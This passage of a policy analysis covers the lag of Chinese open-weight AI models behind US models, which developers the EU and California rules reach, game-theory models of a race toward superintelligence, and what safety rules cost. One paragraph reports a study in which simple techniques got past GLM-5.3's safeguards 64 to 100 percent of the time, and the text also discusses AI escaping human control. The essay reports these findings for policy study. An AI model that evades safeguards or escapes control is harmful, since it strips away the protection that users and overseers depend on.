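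Public benchmarks also tend to make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen or train on them by accident. CAISI's estimate of a long gap for DeepSeek V4 rests partly on two tests the developer could not have seen.

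The measured lag also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The broad estimates show no steady trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The gap in cybersecurity may have narrowed, since AISI had measured six to ten months through most of 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a longer estimate of six to 12 months for China's lag in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

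Some of these numbers rest on little data. When CAISI compared Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with American models, it had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks. A regulator also needs to know how far behind the best developer outside its jurisdiction is, and all of the open-weight estimates are only proxies for that. Amazon's Ergo is open-weight but American, and a Chinese company might have a closed model better than its open-weight ones.

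Public tests support an estimate of three or four months for a follower's lag in general ability, though the secret tests suggest the lag is somewhat longer. For cyberattacks, a lag of six or seven months fits the most recent evidence. There is much less evidence about the lag in automating AI research, the ability that people with short timelines worry about most.

### What a benchmark lag leaves out

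Laboratories do not release every model they have, and Raschka notes that they may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, Moonshot's real lag would be about five months rather than three, unless Moonshot had also held its own model back. Nobody outside the companies can reliably correct for this. The regulated company's head start gives the public more time only if somebody outside the company learns of the capability before the release.

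The gap in ability that a given lag produces also depends on how fast AI is improving. Using data from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the leaders can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the followers can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks about 4.6 times as long. That wider gap would help a government that hoped to use its own companies' AI as a defense against foreign AI, but it would not delay the arrival of any particular dangerous capability abroad.

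Scores measure what one copy of a model can do, and a country with a tenth of the world's chips can run far fewer copies than the United States. The number of copies matters a great deal for automated research, where thousands might work in parallel, but less for designing a pathogen or breaking into a bank, because a criminal may need only one good answer.

A follower's model can also be more dangerous to the public despite being less capable. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI's earlier tests of DeepSeek's models supported the same conclusion. If total risk depends mostly on the least careful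 developer, as it does where everyone faces the same control problem, then a country could govern 90 percent of the frontier and still not govern that developer.

### Whom the laws can reach

Governments have the most power over developers within their territory. They can inspect a laboratory, seize its computers and prosecute its managers, even if it never releases a model. The United States has this power over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and China has it over Moonshot and Z.ai.

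A government has weaker control when it regulates through access to its market. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and even if the model is free. A foreign provider whose model presents systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open-weight. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. So a Chinese company that posts a sufficiently powerful model online owes the EU much the same safety reports as OpenAI does, at least in law.

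In practice, EU rules constrain a foreign AI company only if it cares about losing European customers or the EU can collect a fine. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI (2026). The maximum fine for a company of that size, €15 million, would be a substantial loss, but EU regulators would have to collect it from a company based in Beijing.

Open weights weaken this hold further. The EU can order a provider to withdraw a model, but the order does not affect copies people have already downloaded in Brazil or Singapore. It also cannot keep the model's safeguards in place. When NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, published the GLM-5.2 tests, it noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

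A country can't govern a model at all if it never leaves a foreign company. If Moonshot used a new model in Beijing only to speed up its own research, neither the EU nor California would have a practical way to learn that the model existed. People who expect advanced AI soon should worry more about this gap than about the one for downloads.

### Which Chinese developers the rules cover

SB 53 probably misses most of the specialist Chinese laboratories. As of October 2025, DeepSeek's latest models had used too little computing power for the law to cover them. Z.ai also falls well short of the $500 million in annual revenue that triggers the heavier duties. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, its revenue would pass $500 million in 2028, and the heavier duties would begin in 2029. Until then, Z.ai might have to file only basic reports with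 California, and would face no fine for failing to file them.

Alibaba and Tencent easily exceed the act's revenue threshold, which counts everything a developer and its affiliates earn, not just their AI revenue. Whether the act covers them therefore depends on whether they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Moonshot and DeepSeek are harder to classify because outsiders mostly have to estimate both their revenue and the size of their recent training runs. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a revenue threshold is a bad way to catch Chinese developers.

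The EU's line of 10^25 operations catches more of them. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter the model actively uses and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Alibaba has said that it trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. A model with 50 billion active parameters and that much data would need

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations,

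which is just over the European line and about a ninth of the way to the American one. Later fine-tuning would add to the total. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds if it falls below the line. The strongest Chinese models of late 2026 have therefore probably come under the EU rules wherever their developers offer them in Europe. No Chinese company was among the signatories of the EU's code of practice that the Commission listed in August 2025, though that does not free them from the Act's duties.

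The EU has the widest legal claim over foreign AI developers but little power to enforce it, and none of the leading developers are based there. California has real power over the leading developers but almost none over the companies a few months behind them.

### A window of three months or seven

Suppose a regulated company's model proves able to find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software without human help. An open-weight model from a company that the rules don't reach would be able to do the same three months later by Raschka's broad estimate, or seven months later by the upper end of Barry's estimate for cybersecurity.

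In month 0, regulation covers 100 percent of this danger. Over the following two years, anyone with enough hardware has the capability for 21 of the 24 months if the lag is three months, and for 17 if it is seven. The longer lag therefore reduces the exposure by only about a fifth over two years, but by nearly half over one year, from nine months to five. So a lag matters more to someone who thinks the outcome will be settled within a year of the capability's appearance, for example because the leaders' AI will by then have transformed the defenses or the research itself.

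If the company released the model, it would have to report to the public and to the EU's AI Office immediately. If it kept the model in-house, the confidential quarterly summary that California requires could, in the worst case, arrive as late as the week the open-weight model came out.

In either window, reporting could do several useful things:

- It could alert officials that the capability exists, so that government testers know what to look for in the next open-weight models.
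- Software companies could start looking for the flaws that such a model would find, and could ask for access to the model to help them.
- Governments could ask the follower to hold back its weights. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety checks, according to eWeek, so a short delay is not out of the question.
- Legislators and the public would have evidence of a real danger in place of a forecast.

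With seven months instead of three, more of the repairs would reach the people who need them, because banks, hospitals and power companies test updates before installing them. Some of their equipment is hard to update at all.

Reporting has other limits in both cases. It gives no government the power to stop the second developer from training its model or publishing the weights, and nobody can recall published copies. It does not make anyone install a fix, and it helps little when defenses take longer to build than the window lasts. Seven months would be short if the capability were designing a pathogen. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorized about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. If the capability were escaping human control, it is not clear what outsiders would do with the warning.

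Something similar to the cybersecurity example happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 came out about five months later with similar abilities and weak safeguards. The head start was valuable, but a transparency rule would not have created it. Anthropic chose to restrict the model, and SB 53 would have let it publish a report and sell Mythos to everyone on the same day.

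Five months was also not enough to finish the work. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can thus use a fix to find a flaw before most people have installed the fix. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes that month's wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some called "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. Emergency responders were strained, though Lambert took their work as a sign that the system was functioning.

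## Whether rivals would keep racing

People who expect foreign developers to keep racing usually describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, a rival would keep racing even after signing an agreement to stop. But it could instead be that each country would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Which situation they are in depends largely on how bad their governments think losing control of AI would be, and on how close the race is.

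### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Game theorists model such a situation as two countries that each choose to race or hold back, with a payoff to each country for every combination of choices. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best people at every kind of mental work.) Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

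With these numbers, both countries prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but they still race because racing gives each country 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because each knows the other would gain by breaking it.

In a trust game, also called a stag hunt, a country does better by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back, and by racing if it expects its rival to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the country it overtakes gets 0. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the countries expect of each other.

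Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, puts the United States and China in a trust game, in which each government would rather not build it if confident that the other would hold back. They start from the premises of those who favor racing, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a rival that saw defeat coming might attack the leader's data centers first. AI strong enough to overwhelm a nuclear power could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to keep control. Even if they kept it, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming power over their own country.

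This is a good argument about what well-informed governments should want. But it predicts their behavior only if they take all three dangers seriously, and Katzke and Futerman give an example of how they might not. In it, American officials put the chance of losing control of superintelligence at 10 percent if they build it, and the chance that China builds it at 20 percent if they don't. If the officials regard human extinction and Chinese domination as equally bad, they will build it.

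*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the first formal model of a race to build AI. Several teams compete to finish first, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger can grow with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. This is a point in favor of national rules, which can stop developers in the same country from undercutting one another on safety.

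They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that cutting corners on safety could put it in front. Transparency rules could therefore do some harm if companies used published test results to judge how much risk to take. Publishing a company's safeguards is less likely to have this effect because it reveals little about who is ahead.

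### A model with a price on losing control

In that early model, a disaster could never be worse for a team than total defeat by its bitterest enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, removed this ceiling. Their model has two countries, a leader and a follower, each of which chooses once between racing toward superintelligence and pausing. Five quantities determine what they do:

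- **The lead** is how far the leader's ability to build superintelligence exceeds the follower's. It is 0 when the two are equal.
- **The winner's advantage, *W*,** runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything, and at 0 a safe win by the rival is as good as one's own.
- **The safety level, *s*,** is the chance that a country keeps control of its AI if it wins. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The 15 percent risk is Roussel and colleagues' estimate, based on surveys of AI researchers.
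- **The cost of lost control, *C*,** is how bad a catastrophe would be on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both countries pay it, whoever loses control.
- **The uncertainty, *σ*,** (sigma) is how much luck there is in who wins. When it is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

A pause in this model is really slow and careful development, since a country that pauses can still win. If *s₁* is a country's own safety level and *s₂* is its rival's, its expected payoff is

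chance of winning × [*s₁* − (1 − *s₁*)*C*] + chance of losing × [*s₂*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s₂*)*C*].

The first bracket is the country's payoff from winning, which is 1 if it keeps control and −*C* if it does not. The second is its payoff from losing, which is whatever the rival leaves over if the rival keeps control and −*C* if the rival does not.

Safety slows a country down. Its chance of winning is

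1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*σ*)),

where *d* is its lead (negative for the follower) plus the difference *s₂* − *s₁*. With the values above, a country that pauses while its rival races gives up 0.15 of its lead.

Take the harshest of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. If the countries are equal, each has a 50 percent chance of winning when they make the same choice, but a racer beats a pauser 82 percent of the time. If losing control costs 5, each country faces these payoffs:

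| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| Race | 0.08 | −0.33 |

This is a trust game, in which a country does better by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races. If the harm from losing control is set at only 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Against a rival that pauses, racing then yields 0.57 and pausing yields 0.50. Against a rival that races, racing yields 0.28 and pausing yields 0.06. The two cases differ only in how much the countries fear a catastrophe, not in how hostile they are.

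Each country has two thresholds for *C*. Let *L* be its chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *b* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*, with *s* the racing level of 0.85. The country pauses alongside a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*b*)) × *L* − 1,

and it pauses even against a rival that races if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*b* − 1) × *L* − 1.

In this example, *b* is 1.5, and a country joins a mutual pause once *C* reaches about 5.18*L* − 1 but pauses alone only once *C* reaches about 19.73*L* − 1. For equal countries, *L* is one half, so these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Between those values, two governments that would both prefer a mutual pause may still race because neither trusts the other to stop. An agreement that each could rely on would lead them to pause.

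Roussel and colleagues give names to the four possible results:

- **Preemption:** both countries race, because neither fears a catastrophe enough to hold back.
- **Trust:** a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause without needing an agreement.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it.

Subversion requires one country to be ahead of the other. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, it can pause and still be 0.05 ahead of a follower that races, which gives it a 62 percent chance of winning. It will therefore pause even if the follower races, once *C* reaches only 1.4. The follower then races if *C* is below 3.6 and pauses if it is above. The table shows how these thresholds change as the lead grows.

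| Lowest *C* at which | Equal countries | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| The follower pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| The follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 13.4 | 16.4 |
| **Range in which an agreement decides the result** | **1.6 to 8.9** | **2.8 to 4.3** | **None** |

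Coordination matters most when the rivals are close. Equal countries need an agreement over a wide range of values of *C*, but that range shrinks to nothing once one country's lead exceeds about 0.13. Beyond that lead, if *C* is high enough for the follower to join a mutual pause, the leader would pause even without an agreement, and at a lower *C* the follower races whatever the leader does. A mutual pause also holds at a lower *C* when the countries are equal (1.6, compared with 3.6 at a lead of 0.2), because a follower far behind has more to gain by cheating.

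Goldstein and Salib (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They compared the competition to a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, about ten miles ahead of the other, might reasonably run, but two runners who start side by side should agree to call off the race.

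Goldstein and Salib disagree with Roussel and colleagues, though, about how the leading country would behave. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country with a comfortable lead has reason to slow down for the sake of safety. Goldstein and Salib argue that if AI speeds up its own improvement, each further step ahead is worth more than the last, so a country that is already winning has reason to go faster. People who expect advanced AI soon should take that possibility seriously.

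### How much the thresholds depend on the assumptions

With *W* = 1, defeat is worth 0, so a *C* of 1.6 means that a government considers losing control to be 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Officials race if they think conquest by the rival would be as bad as extinction (*C* = 0), but would pause alone if they think extinction is ten times worse. Nobody has measured what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe, so the model can't yet predict their choices.

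A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal countries join a mutual pause once *C* reaches 0.8 and pause alone once it reaches 5.9. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) give reasons to think the prize is small. They argue that competition in AI has no finish line, and like Abiri, they expect any lead to fade quickly. They discuss an exception for AI that improves itself exponentially, but they doubt this will happen because progress usually brings diminishing returns and chips and electricity are limited. Someone who expects such self-improvement within two years will put *W* close to 1.

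Increasing the role of luck also helps. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal countries to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage.

The lead is harder to interpret, because the model doesn't convert it into months. The best Chinese models trail by roughly three to eight months, depending on the test, which could correspond to a lead of 0.05 or 0.5. At 0.05, American restraint could depend entirely on an agreement, while at 0.5 it would hardly depend on China. Governments would learn more from an estimate of how many months a serious pause would set the United States back, compared with China's lag, than from further work on the equations.

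The model also ends when one country builds superintelligence, so only the winner's care matters. This is the "best-shot" view of safety, which anyone arguing for national limits has to reject. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build superintelligence too. A careful winner would then get less safety from its care, but racing would also become more dangerous for everyone, so it isn't obvious which way the thresholds would move. They expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more countries. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a decade of safety.

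Countries in the model can only race or pause, which is its largest gap for anyone interested in today's laws. Transparency rules require neither, so the thresholds apply directly only to a moratorium. But one can add intermediate safety levels to the same payoff function. Suppose two equal countries are racing, each with a 15 percent risk, and one considers cutting its own risk while the other carries on. A cut to 14 percent is worthwhile once *C* reaches about 3.5, a cut to 10 percent once it reaches about 4.5, and a full pause only once it reaches 8.9.

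Small steps are thus much easier to justify unilaterally than a full stop, even though the calculation assumes that every gain in safety slows development. A measure that made AI safer without slowing development would be worthwhile at any *C*, whatever the rival did. Transparency rules hardly slow development, but how much safer they make AI is less certain.

### When holding back alone never pays

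Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a simpler model for the research organization RAND. Two equal countries choose between a normal and an accelerated program, and exactly one of them will get AGI first. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them *c*. With *G* for the difference between coming first and coming second, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

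(0.5 − *x*) × *G* > *c*

and in a trust game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if *c* is larger. If the slower country's chance is 18 percent, as it is for equal countries in the example above, the shared cost must exceed 32 percent of the prize before mutual restraint becomes stable.

A country in this model always accelerates if its rival does. The shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once the rival has started, joining in adds no shared harm and lets the country compete for the prize. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that pauses alone might still win, and if it does, the world is safe. This assumption leads to their finding that a frightened enough country would pause alone. The assumption is plausible for a country with a comfortable lead, but much less so for one that is behind.

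*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, assumes that nobody wins anything if both sides refrain from building superintelligence. Under that assumption, the race is a trust game once the chance of losing control exceeds 1/(1 + *D*), where *D* is how many times worse a catastrophe would be than winning would be good. For someone who thinks it nine times worse, the threshold is 10 percent. At the 15 percent risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, *D* must be at least 5.7 for the race to be a trust game, far above their figure of 1.6 for equal countries. Their figure is lower because countries that pause in their model can still win the prize safely later. The higher figure is more relevant to a ban with no end date, which would require both countries to give up the prize.

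Abraham and colleagues also let the game continue over many rounds. In each round, AGI has some chance of arriving and ending the game, and until then the countries earn returns from ordinary progress. Repetition can support cooperation because a country that cheats in one round can expect its rival to retaliate in the next, but only if the game is likely to last that long.

Suppose racing would bring a net gain of 1 if AGI arrived in the current round. With a 10 percent chance of arrival per round, mutual restraint holds if it earns a country at least 0.11 more in the meantime than racing alone would. With a 50 percent chance, it must earn at least 1 more. Short timelines therefore make it harder for rivals to deter each other from racing by threatening retaliation. Restraint may not earn more in the meantime anyway, since the companies with the best models tend to earn the most from them.

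Other studies disagree on whether rivals would keep racing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that adding existential risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their investments while acknowledging that the result could be catastrophic. In Tan's model, each can move at any moment, so neither can safely wait. These models disagree mostly because they rest on different assumptions about timing and about what a country gives up by pausing, and none has been tested against a real race to build AI.

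### How much trust is enough

Katzke and Futerman point out that in a trust game, a country should hold back as long as the chance that its rival is doing the same exceeds a critical level, and that this level falls as a race becomes worse compared with mutual restraint. In their example, where mutual restraint has a payoff of 10, the critical level is one in nine.

The payoffs of Roussel and colleagues give a less reassuring range. For equal countries with a *C* of 5, pausing is the better choice if the rival is more than about 20 percent likely to pause. With a *C* of 2, the rival has to be more than 79 percent likely to pause. Rather poor inspections could therefore be enough for governments that are terrified of losing control, but those that are only worried would need good ones.

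The best argument against a trust-based agreement is that a country could gain quickly from cheating. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "breakout" from an agreement would be too easy, because a few months' lead could become permanent once AI began to improve itself. Hunter Ash, whom the forum post also quotes, argued that a country can retaliate against a nuclear attack but would have no way to retaliate against a rival's superintelligence if it had kept its promise not to build its own. Ash thought the risk of losing control would have to be well above 50 percent for restraint to make sense.

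Ash is right that there would be no retaliation, but the 50 percent figure doesn't follow. A country that fears its rival will secretly build superintelligence has a reason to demand inspections. Its own desire to cheat on a rival that kept its word depends on how it weighs a win against a catastrophe. The forum post's formula puts the crossover between cheating and complying at 10 percent for a *D* of 9. Aschenbrenner's objection is harder to answer. If a secret project could succeed in the months before anyone noticed it, yearly inspections would be useless, because a country would need to be confident about what its rival was doing now.

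Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to be practical because a superintelligence project would stand out from civilian AI and not yet be part of the economy. This was easier to believe in 2024, when advocates were calling for a government program like the Manhattan Project. In late 2026, companies do the most advanced work in the same data centers they use to serve customers, so an inspector would have to distinguish a dangerous research program from ordinary product work.

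### What Chinese leaders and firms appear to want

All these models assume that both countries understand what superintelligence could do and want it. A government that thinks of superintelligence as science fiction has no reason to race for it or sign a treaty about it. So the premise that rivals will keep racing depends partly on whether China's government takes superintelligence seriously.

Most researchers who have written about this doubt that China is racing for superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach it before the United States. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed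 and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They add that much of the lobbying comes from a technology industry that benefits from it.

Earlier work supports them. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, found that the Chinese Communist Party had not said clearly whether it wanted AI that would let it dominate the world. The Party treated AI as one priority among many and seemed interested mainly in particular applications. When a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, critics noted that its report cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking this kind of decisive advantage. Abraham and colleagues also mention signs that China cares more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. On this view, China is a fast follower, willing to stay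 a few months behind while it concentrates on using the technology.

Some evidence suggests that rivals would keep racing. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap toward artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. They took the example from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that used it to argue that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Alibaba's roadmap is not a government plan and may be partly advertising. But American laboratories also began with company roadmaps, and the premise applies to foreign developers as much as to foreign governments.

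China's intentions are also hard to infer from its behavior because it has far fewer advanced chips than the United States. It would concentrate on efficient models and practical uses whether it had no interest in superintelligence or wanted it badly but lacked the chips to try. Observers could distinguish these cases only once China had enough chips to choose. Public statements can't settle the matter either, since a government with a secret project would not announce it.

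Even less is known about how Chinese leaders see the risk of losing control, which affects the thresholds more than anything else. The forum post notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned "loss of control" of AI in a speech, but its author does not know what to make of it. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize the cost of lost control, but their evidence is mostly open letters by Western experts, polls of Americans, and new institutions in Britain, the United States and allied countries. Their evidence also includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Arbel and Tokson point out President Trump rescinded as one of his first acts in office. An increase in *C* for American leaders would do little good if *C* stayed at zero for Chinese leaders.

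The researchers who doubt that China is racing are also a small group, and their papers share authors. Leonard Dung is an author of three of the papers discussed here, and two of Dung's co-authors on the paper by Roussel and colleagues are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. This does not make them wrong, but three papers with shared authors are weaker support than three independent investigations. The papers also rely mainly on English-language sources.

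China's goals may depend on what it thinks the United States wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing could be justified if the opponent were certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and argue that each side can influence the other's choice. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create one, because each country takes the other's investments as proof of hostile intentions.

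Chinese officials can find public evidence that some American leaders see AI as a race. The White House called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. But the United States has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race.

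If China is a fast follower, an agreement is more feasible than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, because a government that isn't seeking a decisive victory gives up less by promising not to seek one. The case against relying on national rules would be weaker but would still hold, because a company that copies the leaders within months and releases its models with poor safeguards can help someone cause a catastrophe, whether its managers fear losing a race or just want customers.

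## What restraint at home does to progress abroad

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months, so an American rule that slowed American companies could end the US lead. It could also slow China, if Chinese companies make much of their progress by copying American ones. Both effects depend on the kind of rule, because a deliberate slowdown would delay the models themselves, while transparency rules such as SB 53 require documents and disclosure.

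### What light rules cost

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates the cost of light rules. Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and that OpenAI might have to spend $25 million to do similar work itself. He expected OpenAI's next large model to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1 percent. People who work at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 percent. He allows another 1 percent for the rules he expected safety advocates to seek next, such as outside audits.

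He then sets this against an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power. If each training run costs 2 percent more, the same budget buys a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times. Alexander also reckons that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. On that scale, the loss is

log(1.02) / log(10) ≈ 0.9 percent of the lead,

or between three and six days. If the rules cost 10 percent, the loss would be two to four weeks.

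Alexander's ratio holds up fairly well. Epoch AI's figures for where chips have ended up since 2022 imply an American advantage of about seven to one, and its figures for who owns them imply about 14 to one before counting smuggled chips. The exact ratio hardly matters, because a 2 percent cost reduces any of them by the same small proportion.

The figure for the training budget is less reliable. If a frontier model cost $2.5 billion to train, the tests alone would add 1 percent to that cost, and the same allowance for staff and delay would bring the total increase to 10 percent. But the leading companies were already doing most of what the state laws require, so the laws add less than the full cost of compliance. Illinois has since passed a law requiring the kind of audit that Alexander expected.

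His estimate of how much time a chip advantage provides is harder to defend. If a tenfold advantage in chips gave a lead of one to two years, China should be that far behind, but most estimates put its lag at three to eight months. Chinese developers must be making up the difference some other way, perhaps by using their chips better or learning from American models.

### Delay and staff time

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Scott Alexander on the blog Strange Loop Canon, accepts most of his points but rejects measuring a rule's burden by its direct cost. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in its legal department, but the essay argues that they slow the business by far more than that. Safety rules could likewise slow each round of experiments and deter talented young researchers who dislike compliance work.

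This is a fair objection, although Alexander's 1 percent already includes delay and staff and is ten times the direct cost. Neither side has measured the slowdown. Alexander relies on the impressions of unnamed laboratory employees, and the reply gives no figure for how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down.

The state laws don't cause delays that accumulate from one model to the next, because a developer needs no official's approval and can train the next model while its staff write up the last one. If a rule instead held up each new generation of models by two weeks, a company that trained three generations a year, each building on the last, would lose six weeks a year. That would be a serious loss for a country that leads by a few months, even if the paperwork cost almost nothing.

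There has been no sign of a serious handicap since SB 53 took effect. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag between open-weight models and the leading models did not shrink between October 2025 and May 2026, so the leading developers, most of them American, had kept their advantage. But the law had been in effect for only five months by then, and many other things affect the lag.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Alexander suggests that security rules could stop Chinese spies from stealing models, and that tracking chips for safety reasons would also make them harder to smuggle. SB 53 supports his argument only modestly, since it requires large developers to describe their security but sets no minimum standard. The Strange Loop Canon essay replies that companies already have billions of dollars at stake in guarding their models, and that theft does not currently seem to drive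 Chinese progress.

Both essays express more concern about rules on the use of AI. Colorado's 2024 act, for example, required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. Alexander thinks China is most likely to win in applications, and that a law like this could discourage thousands of small users who have no compliance department. SB 53 and similar laws place almost no duties on such users.

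### Chip sales matter more

Alexander's best argument compares safety laws with decisions about selling chips to China. His numbers come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The paper projected how much AI computing power each country would gain in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much as China. If smugglers diverted 4 percent of American chips, it would gain about 11 times as much. If China could buy the B30A, a half-sized version of Nvidia's best chip, the United States would gain less than four times as much, and in the most aggressive scenario China would gain slightly more than the United States. Alexander says such sales would reduce the American advantage to about twofold.

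These ratios cover only new chips, so the total American advantage would change more slowly. But a policy that moves the ratio from 31 to 2 would still matter far more than a 2 percent training cost. Alexander points out that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, also favored selling chips to China.

President Trump refused to allow exports of Nvidia's B30A chip to China but allowed exports of the older H200. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) projected that the American advantage in computing power would be 21 to 49 times without exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times with unlimited H200 sales. The January 2026 rule limited sales, but IFP estimated that it could still allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year.

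Most of those chips never reached China. According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them. Nvidia gave no reason, but the Chinese government had been restricting imports of the H200 to make the country less dependent on American technology. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting the Chinese government's approval.

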